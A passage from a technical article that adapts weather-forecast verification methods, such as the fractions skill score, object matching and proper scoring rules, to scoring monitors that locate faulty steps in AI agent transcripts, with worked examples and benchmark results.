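For the near monitor, D is 3. With n = 21, the fault lies in the windows centred on steps 90 to 110, and the flag lies in those centred on steps 93 to 113. Of the 21 windows that contain the fault, 18 also contain the flag, so the score is 18/21 = 0.857. The exact monitor scores 1 and the far monitor scores 0.

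Roberts and Lean's idealized case follows the same rule. They took a band of rain one grid square wide and displaced the forecast by 1, 3, 11 or 21 squares. The FSS was 0 until the window was wider than the displacement, and then rose towards 1. On a large map it reached 0.5 when the window was twice the displacement, which agrees with the formula, since 1 − D/(2D) = 0.5.

The formula needs a correction near the ends of a transcript. Roberts and Lean count everything outside the map as zero and centre windows only on squares inside it. If n = 21 and a transcript has a fault at step 2 and a flag at step 5, 12 windows contain the fault and 15 contain the flag. All 12 contain both, so the score is 24/27 = 0.889 instead of 0.857.

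This matters because faults often come early. In the coding runs of *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error was at step 7. A simple remedy is to also centre windows beyond both ends of the transcript and treat the missing steps as empty. Every step then lies in exactly n windows, and 1 − D/n holds throughout.

### Sudden and gradual loss of credit

With a tolerance of ±10 steps, tolerance accuracy gives full credit to a flag ten steps from the fault and none to a flag eleven steps away. The FSS also uses windows with sharp cutoffs, but it compares one set of windows with another, so credit falls gradually as the flag gets farther from the fault.

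Roberts and Lean considered a Gaussian window, which gives nearby positions more weight than distant ones, but decided that it wouldn't change their results enough to justify the added complexity. For one fault and one flag, a Gaussian window with standard deviation σ gives a credit of approximately exp(−D²/4σ²). The table uses σ = 6.06, the standard deviation of a flat window of 21 steps.

| Steps between flag and fault | Tolerance of ±10 | FSS, n = 21 | Gaussian window |
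|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two gradual scores are close throughout, which supports Roberts and Lean's preference for the simpler one. Both differ sharply from the tolerance score at ten and eleven steps, where one extra step takes the tolerance score from full credit to none.

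A sharp cutoff is easy to explain. Readers know what to expect from "within five steps in 37.4% of runs", whereas an average FSS of 0.45 could describe a monitor that is always moderately close or one that is exact in 45% of runs and far off in the rest. But a tolerance score gives an exact flag the same credit as one at the edge of the window, so it doesn't reward greater precision within the window.

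Both approaches address the poor incentive that exact match creates when a monitor spreads its probability over neighbouring steps. In the earlier example, the monitor assigns a 30% chance to step 20 and 14% to each of steps 98 to 102. With a tolerance of ±2, naming step 100 has a 70% chance of earning credit, compared with 30% for step 20. With a five-step window, the expected FSS is 0.53 for step 100 and 0.30 for step 20.

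### Reporting a curve

Any single window size is hard to justify, so Roberts and Lean plot the FSS against window size. At n = 1, the score measures exact matching. The curve then rises because larger windows allow for larger displacements, and it rises at smaller window sizes when the forecast's displacement errors are smaller.

They suggest finding the smallest scale at which the forecast reaches a target level of skill, since finer detail isn't reliable. Their usual target is halfway between a random forecast's score and a perfect score, or just over 0.5 when events are rare. Antonio and Aitchison (2025), in *How to Derive Skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, object that this target has no obvious meaning and doesn't change with window size.

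The near monitor's FSS is 0.40 at five steps and 0.57 at seven, so it reaches the target at seven. Ebert reads a weather forecast the same way. A seven-hour rain forecast for Brisbane scored only 0.15 out of 1 on a traditional measure for rain above 10 mm an hour, although forecasters would have found it very useful. Its FSS for that rain reached the target at scales of 45 km and above. Ebert picked this forecast because it already looked good, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

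At the far end of the curve, the score depends little on location. Once every window contains the whole transcript, any monitor that raises one flag for one fault scores 1, even if it always names the last step. If the numbers of flags and faults differ, the final score reflects only that difference, so two flags for one fault give 0.8.

StepFinder's results form a similar curve, with tolerance in place of window size. For one fault and one flag, the FSS at window length n exactly equals the flag's average result over the n tolerances from ±0 to ±(n − 1). A flag D steps from the fault fails every tolerance below ±D and passes the rest, so its average is (n − D)/n, which is also the FSS. Readers can therefore calculate the FSS from any benchmark that publishes tolerance accuracy at every k.

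The curve is also the best protection against a window chosen to favour one method. In SIRCA's tests on the hand-crafted runs of Who&When, the version using Kimi-K3 beat the Grok-4.6 version on exact steps, 31.0% to 27.6%. At ±1, the Grok-4.6 version led by 41.4% to 36.2%, so publishing only one of those tolerances would hide the change in ranking.

### Pooling transcripts, including empty ones

A benchmark needs one score for many transcripts, some of which may have no fault or no flag. Mittermaier (2021), in *A "meta" analysis of the Fractions Skill Score* (FSS), examined the equivalent cases in weather forecasting. If neither the forecast nor the observations contain an event, the FSS is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A monitor that correctly flags nothing in a transcript without a fault therefore gets no score for it.

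If only one of the two contains an event, the FSS is 0. A miss therefore scores the same as a false alarm and, as Mittermaier noted in *Understanding the characteristics of the Fractions Skill Score* (2018), a large mismatch scores the same as a small one. In a single faulty run, the silent monitor and the far monitor both score 0, although the far monitor has also sent the reader to the wrong place.

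Mittermaier advises against dropping the zeros, because they represent the misses and false alarms. It is better to sum the numerators and denominators separately over all cases and divide only at the end. Four constructed runs show the difference. They use n = 21, and all sums are multiplied by 21² to give whole numbers.

| Run | Σ (O − M)² | Σ O² + Σ M² | FSS of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with a flag three steps away | 6 | 42 | 0.857 |
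| Fault, no flag | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| No fault, one flag | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| No fault, no flag | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| All four, pooled | 48 | 84 | 0.429 |

Averaging the three defined scores gives 0.286, and dropping the zeros gives 0.857. The pooled score of 0.429 includes all four runs without assigning a separate score to the last one, where it is undefined. The monitor correctly raised no alarm in that run, so the run adds nothing to either sum and doesn't change the pooled score, but a false alarm there would lower it.

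The sums for transcripts should leave out the division in Roberts and Lean's formula by the number of positions. The division makes no difference on a fixed weather map, but transcripts vary in length, and it would make a fault in a 300-step run count a tenth as much as one in a 30-step run.

When each run has at most one fault and one flag, the pooled FSS has a familiar form. With U faulty runs and A alarms, and with credit of 1 − D/n for each flag less than n steps from its fault, it is:

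pooled FSS = 2 × (total credit) ÷ (U + A)

This score is Exact-Step F1 with partial credit in place of exact hits, and the two scores are identical at n = 1. If every run has one fault and the monitor must name one step, as on Who&When, the score is the average credit per run.

Because of the double penalty, the AgentForesight auditor would have raised its Exact-Step F1 from 0.664 to 0.735 by flagging no step wherever it flagged the wrong one.

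With a window of three steps, each of the auditor's 21 one-step misses earns two thirds of a hit. Together with its 97 exact hits, that gives a total credit of at least 111. With 163 faulty runs and 129 alarms, the pooled FSS is at least 222/292 = 0.760. The near misses now help the auditor more than raising no alarm would, but its larger misses still count against it.

More generally, an extra alarm in a faulty run raises the pooled score if its credit is more than half the current score. Since the score can't exceed 1, an alarm that earns more than 0.5 always raises it. This gives the 0.5 level a practical meaning for transcripts that doesn't depend on a random forecast. With a window of n steps, any extra alarm less than n/2 steps from the fault raises the score.

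## Matching flags to faults as whole events

Neighbourhood scores give a flag less credit the further it is from the fault. The score doesn't show whether the flag came early or late, whether it covered too many steps, or which fault it belongs to when a run has several. Object-based scores show these things by treating each rain area, or each flagged span of steps, as one event. They find the events in the forecast and in the observations, match them, and measure each kind of difference separately.

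### Sliding one rain area onto another

Elizabeth Ebert and John McBride published the contiguous rain area method in 2000. It uses a threshold to mark the rain areas on the forecast and observed maps. Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues explain in *Intercomparison of Spatial Verification Methods* that the method then enlarges each area to see which ones overlap, and slides the forecast area across the map to find its best fit with the observed one. The distance and direction of the slide are the displacement error.

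The slide also divides the mean squared error into three parts:

total error = displacement error + volume error + pattern error

The displacement part is how much the slide reduces the squared error. The volume part is the squared difference between the average forecast rain and the average observed rain after the slide. The rest is the pattern part, which comes from differences in shape and fine detail.

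In the constructed transcript, the near monitor's flag has a summed squared error of 2. Sliding it back three steps to the fault reduces this to 0, so all of the error comes from displacement. But the far monitor's flag at step 30 also fits perfectly after a slide of 70 steps. The method therefore needs a limit on the slide, or it will treat any flag as a displaced version of any fault.

Ebert and McBride drew on an earlier technique by Hoffman and colleagues. Casati, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *Forecast verification*, say that technique measures errors directly in physical units such as kilometres, which makes the results easy to interpret. In a transcript, the equivalent is to measure errors in steps, such as "three steps late".

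### Matching by several attributes

The Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE), which Davis and colleagues published in 2006, smooths each map before applying a threshold. This removes specks of rain and joins fragments. MODE can then treat two areas as a single object if one contour at a second, lower threshold encloses both.

The same procedure would also work for a monitor that gives every step a suspicion score. Two high scores with moderately high scores between them would become one flagged span, while two high scores separated by low ones would remain two flags.

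MODE compares each forecast object with each observed object on several attributes, including the distance between their centres, the distance between their edges, their orientation and the ratio of their areas. It converts each comparison into a value Fᵢ between 0 and 1 and combines them into an overall interest value:

interest = Σ cᵢwᵢFᵢ ÷ Σ cᵢwᵢ

The user chooses the weights wᵢ. The factors cᵢ express confidence in each attribute for the pair being compared. Two objects match if their interest value is high enough.

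The confidence factors would matter for transcripts. Suppose closeness has a weight of 2 and similarity of length a weight of 1, with full confidence in both. A one-step flag at the wrong end of the transcript would still have an interest value of 0.33 for a one-step fault, because their lengths match. With the confidence in length set to zero, the matching lengths would no longer add to the interest value.

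Davis and colleagues also extended their approach to time. Casati and colleagues report that the extended version treats rain systems as objects with a duration and measures timing errors as well as displacement. A flagged span also has a start and an end.

### SAL, which doesn't match objects

When the forecast and observed maps both contain many small rain cells, it is almost impossible to decide which cells correspond. *SAL* (Wernli, Paulat and colleagues, 2008) avoids that decision by comparing the structure, amplitude and location of rain over a whole region, such as a river catchment. In the formulas below, f stands for the forecast and o for the observations.

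Amplitude compares D, the average rain over the region:

A = (D_f − D_o) ÷ ½(D_f + D_o)

It runs from −2 to 2, and a forecast of twice the observed rain scores 0.67.

Location has two parts. Write x for the centre of mass of all the rain and d for the greatest distance across the region. SAL also finds the separate rain objects, usually by keeping everything above one fifteenth of the region's maximum. If object n contains a total of Rₙ rain and has its centre at xₙ, the average distance of the objects from the overall centre is r = Σ Rₙ|x − xₙ| ÷ Σ Rₙ. Then:

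L = |x_f − x_o| ÷ d + 2|r_f − r_o| ÷ d

The first term shows whether the rain as a whole is in the wrong place, and the second whether the objects are too scattered or too close together. L runs from 0 to 2.

Structure measures whether the objects are too broad and flat or too small and peaked. Dividing an object's total rain by its highest value gives a scaled volume, Vₙ = Rₙ ÷ Rₙᵐᵃˣ. The average over the objects, weighted by their rain, is V = Σ RₙVₙ ÷ Σ Rₙ, and:

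S = (V_f − V_o) ÷ ½(V_f + V_o)

A perfect forecast scores 0 on all three components. The table shows these scores for the seven monitors, with each flagged step counted as one unit of rain and d set to 199, the distance from the first step to the last.

| Monitor | Structure | Amplitude | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Far | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
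| Wide | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.00 |
| Scattered | 0 | 1.81 | 0.50 |
| Silent | undefined | −2 | undefined |

The components show how each monitor went wrong. The far monitor flagged the right amount but in the wrong place. The wide monitor's flags were in the right place, but there were far too many of them. Each component can mislead when used alone, though. The wide monitor's location score is slightly better than the near monitor's, because the centre of its forty flags is only half a step from the fault. The scattered monitor's flags are also centred on step 100, and only the second term of L measures how far apart they are.

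### What each family of methods detects

By 2007 there were so many new methods that their developers met in Boulder, Colorado, to apply them to a common set of forecasts. Ahijevych and colleagues describe four families of methods. Object-based methods, which they call feature-based, separate errors of position, size and intensity. Neighbourhood methods show the scales at which a forecast performs best. Field methods stretch and shift the whole forecast until it resembles the observations, and treat the amount of distortion as the error. Scale decomposition splits the forecast and observed maps into coarse and fine components and scores each component, which shows whether errors lie in large weather systems or small showers.

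If a monitor counts steps from 1 in a log that counts from 0, all its flags will be one step late. A neighbourhood score would show only that the monitor is accurate to within a few steps, but an object-based or field method would show the constant shift, which the developer could easily correct.

Twenty-four participants, who were scientists, software engineers and mathematicians, also rated three models' forecasts of hourly rain from 1 to 5 in nine cases, most of them twice. For one model, Ahijevych and colleagues compared the average ratings with an index that combines the distance between rain areas with differences in intensity. The correlation was −0.42, which is in the right direction because a lower index means a better forecast. But with only nine cases, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the index agrees with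 expert judgement.

They also warn that the number of ways to define and match objects can be "bewildering" and makes the results somewhat subjective.

### From rain areas to spans of steps

For transcripts, an event is a span of one or more consecutive steps. Matching flagged spans with faulty ones gives four results:

- **Signed displacement** is the first step of the flag minus the first step of the fault. It is +3 for the near monitor and −70 for the far one.
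- **Length ratio** is the number of steps in the flag divided by the number in the fault.
- **Missed faults** are faults without a matching flag.
- **Surplus flags** are flags without a matching fault.

MODE measures the distance between centres, but the distance between first steps is more suitable here because the label for a decisive error marks where the error begins. The wide monitor's span starts 19 steps early, although its centre almost coincides with the fault.

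The sign of the displacement matters because a monitor's errors can lean in one direction. Zhang and colleagues tested RCTA, the method for LongRCA Bench that summarizes a run and retrieves its suspicious steps, and separately examined 41 runs where the fault was in an instruction one agent passed to another. RCTA picked a step after the fault in 40% of its valid answers, and its mean signed displacement was +24 steps. Without the stage that retrieves such instructions, 60% of the answers came after the fault and the mean rose to +32.4. Monitors without access to the instruction evidently tend to flag a step that carried it out. An average of absolute distances would show that the errors were larger, but not their direction.

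### Two faults and three flags

Suppose a 200-step transcript has faults at steps 50 and 58, and a monitor flags steps 57, 66 and 150. The signed displacements are:

| | Flag at 57 | Flag at 66 | Flag at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault at 50 | +7 | +16 | +100 |
| Fault at 58 | −1 | +8 | +92 |

A simple tolerance of ten steps would count the flag at 57 as finding both faults. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each flag with at most one fault and each fault with at most one flag. A maximum matching distance rules out pairs that are too far apart. Without it, a monitor that flagged only steps 57 and 150 would get credit for both faults, although step 150 is 92 steps from the nearer fault.

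A limit of ten steps still leaves two reasonable ways to match the three flags. One is to pair the closest flag and fault first, and the other is to make as many pairs as possible.

| Matching rule | Matched pairs (fault and flag) | Missed faults | Surplus flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair first | 58 and 57 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| As many pairs as possible | 50 and 57, 58 and 66 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

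Making as many pairs as possible gives twice the score of pairing the closest flag and fault first. Taking the closest pair first is the more natural reading, since a flag at step 57 is probably about the fault at step 58. Making as many pairs as possible replaces that good match with two weak ones and counts both as full hits.

Graded credit removes most of this conflict. A matched pair D steps apart gets a credit of 1 − D/11, which falls to zero just beyond the ten-step limit, and the scorer uses the one-to-one matching with the highest total credit. The pair one step apart gets 10/11 = 0.91. The two pairs that are further apart get 4/11 and 3/11, or 0.64 together, so the scorer uses the closest pair. With total credit in place of hits, the score is 2 × 0.91 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.36.

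Suppose the monitor replaces its flags at 57 and 66 with one span covering steps 48 to 60, and keeps the flag at 150. The span contains both faults, but under one-to-one matching it can match only one. The other counts as missed, and F1 is 0.50 if the match counts as a full hit. That seems harsh for a monitor that flagged a short stretch containing both faults. But if one flag could match any number of faults, a single span over the whole transcript would match every fault.

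MODE solves this problem by grouping nearby objects before matching them. If the benchmark joins faults less than ten steps apart, steps 50 to 58 become one event. The monitor's span then matches it with a displacement of −2 and a length ratio of 13/9 = 1.44, leaving only the flag at 150 as surplus. F1 rises to 0.67. Grouping makes sense if the two faults come from the same mistake. If they are independent, it hides the need for two repairs. The benchmark's designers should therefore decide which faults to group before seeing any flags, and should consider the faults' causes as well as their positions.

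### Partial overlap in TRAIL and TELBench

When a monitor can set where a span starts and ends, a common score is the number of steps the flag and the fault share, divided by the total number of steps they cover together. A fault at steps 40 to 49 and a flag at steps 45 to 54 share five of fifteen steps, for a score of 0.33. This works for long spans but gives no credit when a single-step flag narrowly misses a single-step fault.

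TRAIL and TELBench, the research-agent benchmark from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, avoid partial overlap by dividing each transcript into spans beforehand. The monitor chooses from these spans, and each choice is either right or wrong.

In TRAIL, a span is the log's record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes its localization accuracy as the share of predicted spans whose identifier matches that of a labelled span. A monitor therefore gets no credit for flagging the operation just after the faulty one. Spans in such logs can also be nested, and a monitor that flags the outer span gets no credit for an error in the inner one. Under this definition, a monitor can also score 100% by reporting only one error that it is sure of.

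TRAIL's joint accuracy requires the right category as well as the right span. Of the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both measures.

| Model | Location, research tasks (%) | Joint, research tasks (%) | Location, coding tasks (%) | Joint, coding tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| o3 | 53.5 | 9.2 | not tested | not tested |
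| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The coding transcripts were too long for o3. On research tasks, it located errors almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its joint score for locating and naming them was half of Gemini's. A low joint score therefore doesn't show that a monitor looked in the wrong place.

TELBench's spans are longer than single operations. Wang and colleagues keep repeated searches, retries and related reading in one span if they serve the same local aim. This gives some tolerance for small errors in location. A monitor that flags the second of three failed searches still picks the right span, but a flag just across a span boundary gets no credit.

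The benchmark reports precision, recall and F1 over these spans, along with the share of runs in which the monitor's earliest flagged span is the earliest faulty one. A monitor can score well on F1 and poorly on the first-error measure, or the reverse, because the labels include both the span that introduced a mistake and the spans that reuse it. Suppose an agent makes an unsupported claim in span 3 and relies on it in spans 7, 10 and 12. A monitor that flags only the last three spans has an F1 of 0.86 but misses the first error, while one that flags only span 3 finds the first error but has an F1 of 0.40.

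The published results show a milder version of this. With DRIFT, the paper's method for checking whether an agent's claims have support, GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 than DeepSeek-V3.2 (52.5% against 50.5%) but found the first error less often (20.8% against 23.7%). The best combination, DRIFT with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the first error in 32.2% of the easier runs and 12.0% of the harder ones. Its precision on the harder runs was 68.4%, so most of the spans it flagged were faulty, even though it rarely found the first error.

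The wording of the task can also change how many spans a monitor flags. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which tests another method on TELBench, uses a prompt with instructions to return a sparse set of spans and to mark the earliest harmful commitment and any later spans that explicitly rely on it. Without that instruction, a monitor might stop at the first error and lose recall for a reason unrelated to its ability.

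### Average distance and the runs it leaves out

Another approach is to report the average distance between flags and faults. AgentForesight's Absolute Step Shift is the mean absolute distance over faulty runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. It leaves out faulty runs in which the monitor raised no alarm, because there is no flag to measure from, and false alarms in sound runs.

A monitor that rarely raises an alarm can look precise. On research and question-answering tasks, the monitor AgentDebug-7B had an average shift of 1.00 step, second only to AgentForesight's 0.54. But its Exact-Step F1 was 2.8%, the lowest of the fifteen monitors tested on those tasks. On mathematics tasks it detected no faulty runs, so its average shift was undefined.

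AgentForesight raised no flag in more of the faulty runs than its strongest rivals did. Readers can use Zhang and colleagues' results to recalculate the average over all 163 faulty runs, treating each run without a flag as if it had one a fixed number of steps from the fault.

| Monitor | Silent faulty runs | Average shift when it raised an alarm | Silence counted as 5 steps | Silence counted as 10 steps |
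|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 38 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 1.77 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 2.67 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

AgentForesight's threefold lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrinks to about a quarter with a penalty of five steps and almost disappears with a penalty of ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves ahead only when the penalty exceeds ten steps, and runs in this dataset average only 11.5 steps. The lead is real, but smaller than the published averages make it look.

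A few large errors can also dominate an average. AgentForesight's 125 alarms in faulty runs were off by a total of about 74 steps. Of these alarms, 97 were exact and 21 were off by one step, so the other seven account for about 53 of the 74 steps.

LongRCA Bench similarly excludes answers that are missing, non-numeric or outside the transcript from its mean absolute error, although it counts them as wrong in its accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues average the valid answers within each of the five task sources, then weight each source by its total number of runs. If a monitor gave ten valid answers on a source with a hundred runs, the average error of those ten would be weighted as if it came from all hundred.

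The exclusion probably matters little for RCTA. In a test on 200 runs, between 188 and 197 answers were valid, depending on which parts of the method Zhang and colleagues removed. But the average distance would be misleading for a monitor that often gave no answer, so a benchmark that reports it should also report the share of runs included in the average.

### Distances that allow for silence

Gilleland (2021), in *Novel measures for summarizing high-resolution forecast performance*, addresses cases where either map is empty. Most distance measures fail in these cases. Some have a special rule for them, but then adding a single rainy point to an empty map can change the score drastically, even though the map is almost the same.

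Gilleland's measures start from two quantities. Let A be the set of flagged steps and B the set of faulty ones. The first quantity, y₁, is the number of steps that belong to only one of the sets. The second, y₂, adds up the distance from every flag to the nearest fault and from every fault to the nearest flag. Their product y is 0 for a perfect match, and it gives two scores:

G = y^(1/3)

Gβ = max(1 − y/β, 0)

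G is lower for better forecasts. Gβ is 1 for a perfect match and falls to 0 when the error reaches β, a level the user chooses.

If only one set is empty, every distance to it is set to a fixed large value, such as the size of the map. The table uses 200, the length of the transcript. If both sets are empty, y is 0, so a monitor that correctly flags nothing gets a perfect score.

| Monitor | y₁ | y₂ | y |
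|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Silent | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Far | 2 | 140 | 280 |
| Last | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Wide | 39 | 400 | 15,600 |
| Scattered | 21 | 1,005 | 21,105 |

This ranks the near monitor above silence, and the far, last and scattered monitors below it, without any matching. Only the wide monitor is ranked wrongly. It should be above silence, but both quantities grow with every extra flag.

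Multiplying by y₁ also makes the score hard to exploit. A score that only averaged the distance from each fault to its nearest flag would improve with every added flag, and Gilleland notes that measures of this type are open to hedging because they are not very sensitive to the number of events in a forecast.

The fixed value for an empty set determines when a flag scores better than silence. For one fault and one flag D steps apart, y is 2 × 2D = 4D. With no flag, y equals the fixed value, so the flag scores better only if D is less than a quarter of that value. If the fixed value is the transcript's length, a flag up to 49 steps away beats silence in a 200-step run, and one up to 249 steps away beats it in a 1,000-step run. With a fixed value of 40, the flag would have to be fewer than ten steps away in either run.

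### When there is nothing to match

Roberts and Lean, who developed the fractions skill score, objected that matching objects works only if the forecast is good enough for its objects to have recognizable counterparts. With a maximum matching distance of ten steps, for example, the far monitor's flag at step 30 matches nothing, so the result is one missed fault and one surplus flag, with no displacement. A flag 11 steps from the fault would get the same result as this one, which is 70 steps away. Removing the limit gives a displacement of −70 but also counts the fault as found.

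This is a serious weakness in weather forecasting, because a poor forecast of a real storm still contains information about the storm. It matters less for the far monitor. A flag 70 steps from the fault is probably not about that fault, so the double penalty of a miss and a false alarm is reasonable, and it correctly puts the far monitor below a monitor that raises no flags in a pooled score.

The objection is stronger against measurements taken only from matched pairs. On LongRCA Bench, even RCTA came within five steps of the fault in only 37.4% of runs. With a matching distance of five steps, signed displacement would describe just over a third of its answers, and the average distance could never exceed five steps, however far off the unmatched answers were. A weaker monitor with only a few lucky matches could have a smaller average distance than a better one.

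## Vague flagging: when tolerance pays for covering the fault instead of locating it

Tolerance windows, neighbourhood scores and event matching all give credit to a flag that is close to the fault but not on it. A monitor can get that credit without locating the fault if it flags so much of the transcript that some flag is bound to be close. Vague flagging of this kind takes three forms. A monitor can mark one wide span, as the wide monitor does with steps 81 to 120. It can scatter single flags through the run, as the scattered monitor does with every tenth step. If it gives each step a suspicion score, it can also assign low scores to many steps, as the spread monitor does by giving 1/40 to each of steps 81 to 120.

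Some monitors over-flag even without an incentive. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six frontier models as judges of agent runs, and every one was biased, either flagging too many sound runs or missing real failures. A score that rewards extra flags would reinforce over-flagging in any monitor trained or selected with it.

### Recall within five steps

Recall within five steps is the share of faults that have a flag at most five steps away. Other flags don't affect it, so the wide and scattered monitors both get a perfect score. The time-tolerant F-score also counts the share of flags that have a fault within the window. It is one of more than twenty metrics that *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts into a common notation. The table compares both measures with the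 fractions skill score (FSS) at a window of 21 steps.

| Monitor | Recall within five steps | Precision within five steps | Time-tolerant F-score | FSS, n = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Wide | 1 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Scattered | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Silent | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding precision helps a lot only if the benchmark counts flagged steps. Some event-based scores count flagged spans instead. The wide monitor's single flag overlaps the single fault, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1. A span covering all 200 steps would get the same scores. The composite F-score avoids this by counting recall in events and precision in steps, which gives the wide monitor 0.05. But the composite F-score has no tolerance, so the near monitor gets 0.

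### The FSS and the three forms

The FSS compares the number of flags in each window as well as their position, so it heavily penalizes both the wide monitor and the scattered one. With all sums multiplied by 21², the fault contributes 21 to the denominator and the wide monitor's forty flags contribute 14,560. Their overlap is 440, and the score is twice the overlap divided by the denominator, which is 880/14,581, or 0.06.

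That is arguably too harsh. A single flag 19 steps from the fault scores 0.10, although it misses the fault, which the wide span includes. The scattered monitor also scores slightly higher than the wide one, although its flags carry no information about the fault.

Pooling makes the FSS even harsher on wide flags. Suppose a monitor flags only the exact step in 99 runs and flags a span like the wide monitor's in one. Each exact answer adds 42 to both the numerator and the denominator of the pooled FSS, while the wide answer adds 880 to the numerator and 14,581 to the denominator. The pooled score is 5,038/18,739, or 0.27, so one vague answer in a hundred lowers the score by almost three quarters. A benchmark that pools the FSS therefore needs some limit on the number of flags in each run.

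Spreading suspicion thinly has the opposite effect. The spread monitor covers the same forty steps as the wide one but scores 0.73. This beats any sharp flag six or more steps from the fault. A sharp flag ten steps away, for example, scores 0.52.

The spread monitor and the flag ten steps away have the same overlap with the fault, 11, so the spread monitor's advantage comes from the denominator. A sharp flag adds 21 to it, while the spread suspicion adds only 9.1, because squaring small fractions makes them smaller still. A monitor that had read nothing and gave 1/200 to every step would score 0.19, well above a confident flag in the wrong part of the transcript.

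### When the FSS favours more flags and smoother ones

Antonio worked out in general when a forecast can raise its FSS by becoming less accurate. The analysis describes the window fractions with four quantities. R is the forecast's average fraction divided by the observed average, so a value above 1 means over-prediction. Q is the same ratio for the standard deviations, so a value below 1 means that the forecast is too smooth. C is the observed standard deviation divided by the observed average, and r is the correlation between forecast and observation. The score is then:

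FSS = 2(R + QC²r) ÷ (1 + R² + C²(1 + Q²))

A perfect forecast has R = Q = r = 1. If Q is 1, the value of R that gives the highest score is:

R = √(1 + 2C² + C⁴r²) − C²r

This equals 1 when the correlation is perfect and rises above 1 as the correlation weakens. Over-prediction therefore improves the score unless the forecast matches the observations almost perfectly or the windows are very large. The gain exceeds 0.05 only when r is below about 0.5, and it is largest at medium window sizes.

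For one fault in 200 steps and a window of 21, C² is about 8.5. With r = 0.5, the best R is about 1.76, so the score peaks when the monitor reports about three quarters more than it should, although this raises the score by less than 0.02. Adding an actual flag can raise the score more, because it also changes the correlation. One flag at step 90 scores 0.52, but flags at steps 90 and 110 score 0.68, even though there is only one fault and both flags are at least ten steps from it.

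Smoothing also raises the FSS, but at a correlation of 0.5 the best amount of smoothing adds only about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 for the Brier divergence skill score, a similar measure with an independent reference. The spread monitor's lead of 0.21 over a flag ten steps away is much larger because Antonio holds the correlation fixed while changing the smoothness, whereas spreading the suspicion over forty steps also raises the correlation, from about 0.47 to about 0.77. Antonio acknowledges that these quantities change together in real forecasts.

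Antonio recommends using the FSS only with percentile thresholds, which mark the same share of positions in the forecast and the observations and so remove any gain from over-prediction. If a monitor scores every step, the benchmark can apply this rule by keeping as many of the highest-scoring steps as there are labelled faults, but this is not possible if the monitor returns only flags. For such yes-or-no forecasts, Antonio suggests the Brier divergence skill score, which never rewards over-prediction but is more vulnerable to smoothing.

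### Hedging and proper scoring rules

A score is open to hedging if a forecaster can expect a better result by reporting something other than what it believes. A proper scoring rule rules this out. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for reporting the probabilities F when the fault turns out to be at y. Pic and colleagues define the rule as proper if, for a forecaster whose real belief is G and for any other report F:

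expected S(G, y) ≤ expected S(F, y)

Both expectations use the probabilities in G. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the minimum.

The FSS fails this test. Suppose a monitor assigns probability 1 to there being exactly one fault, with equal probability for each step from 81 to 120. Its honest report is 1/40, or 0.025, for each of those steps. The table compares this report with three others, again for windows of 21 steps. The last column gives the expected value of Σ(O − M)², the sum of squared differences between the observed and reported window fractions, multiplied by 21².

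| Report | Expected FSS (higher is better) | Expected squared difference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.038 for each of the forty steps | 0.66 | 14.4 |
| 0.025 for each of the forty steps (honest) | 0.60 | 11.9 |
| One sharp flag at step 100 | 0.52 | 20.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 21.0 |

The monitor gets its best FSS by reporting a total of 1.52 faults when it assigns 100% probability to there being exactly one. The squared difference is lowest for the honest report.

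That squared difference is the numerator in the FSS, where Roberts and Lean divide it by a reference that includes the forecast. Pic and colleagues give a general method for building proper scores, which applies the same transformation to the forecast and the observation, scores the results with a proper rule, and adds up the scores with fixed weights. Without the division, the squared difference fits this method, with averaging over a window as the transformation and squared error as the rule. A benchmark can therefore give credit for near misses without rewarding hedging, provided that monitors report probabilities.

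A proper score penalizes even honest vagueness. The expected squared difference is 1.6 for an honest monitor that has narrowed the fault to five steps, 11.9 for one that has narrowed it to forty, and 18.9 for one that has no idea where the fault is and spreads its suspicion over all 200. The 18.9 is also a fairer baseline than the 21.0 for silence, because any monitor can get it without reading anything.

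Pic and colleagues caution that a proper score isn't necessarily informative. Propriety guarantees that the true probabilities get the best score on average, but not that the score will rank two imperfect monitors sensibly, so they recommend using several scores together.

### Which step a monitor should name

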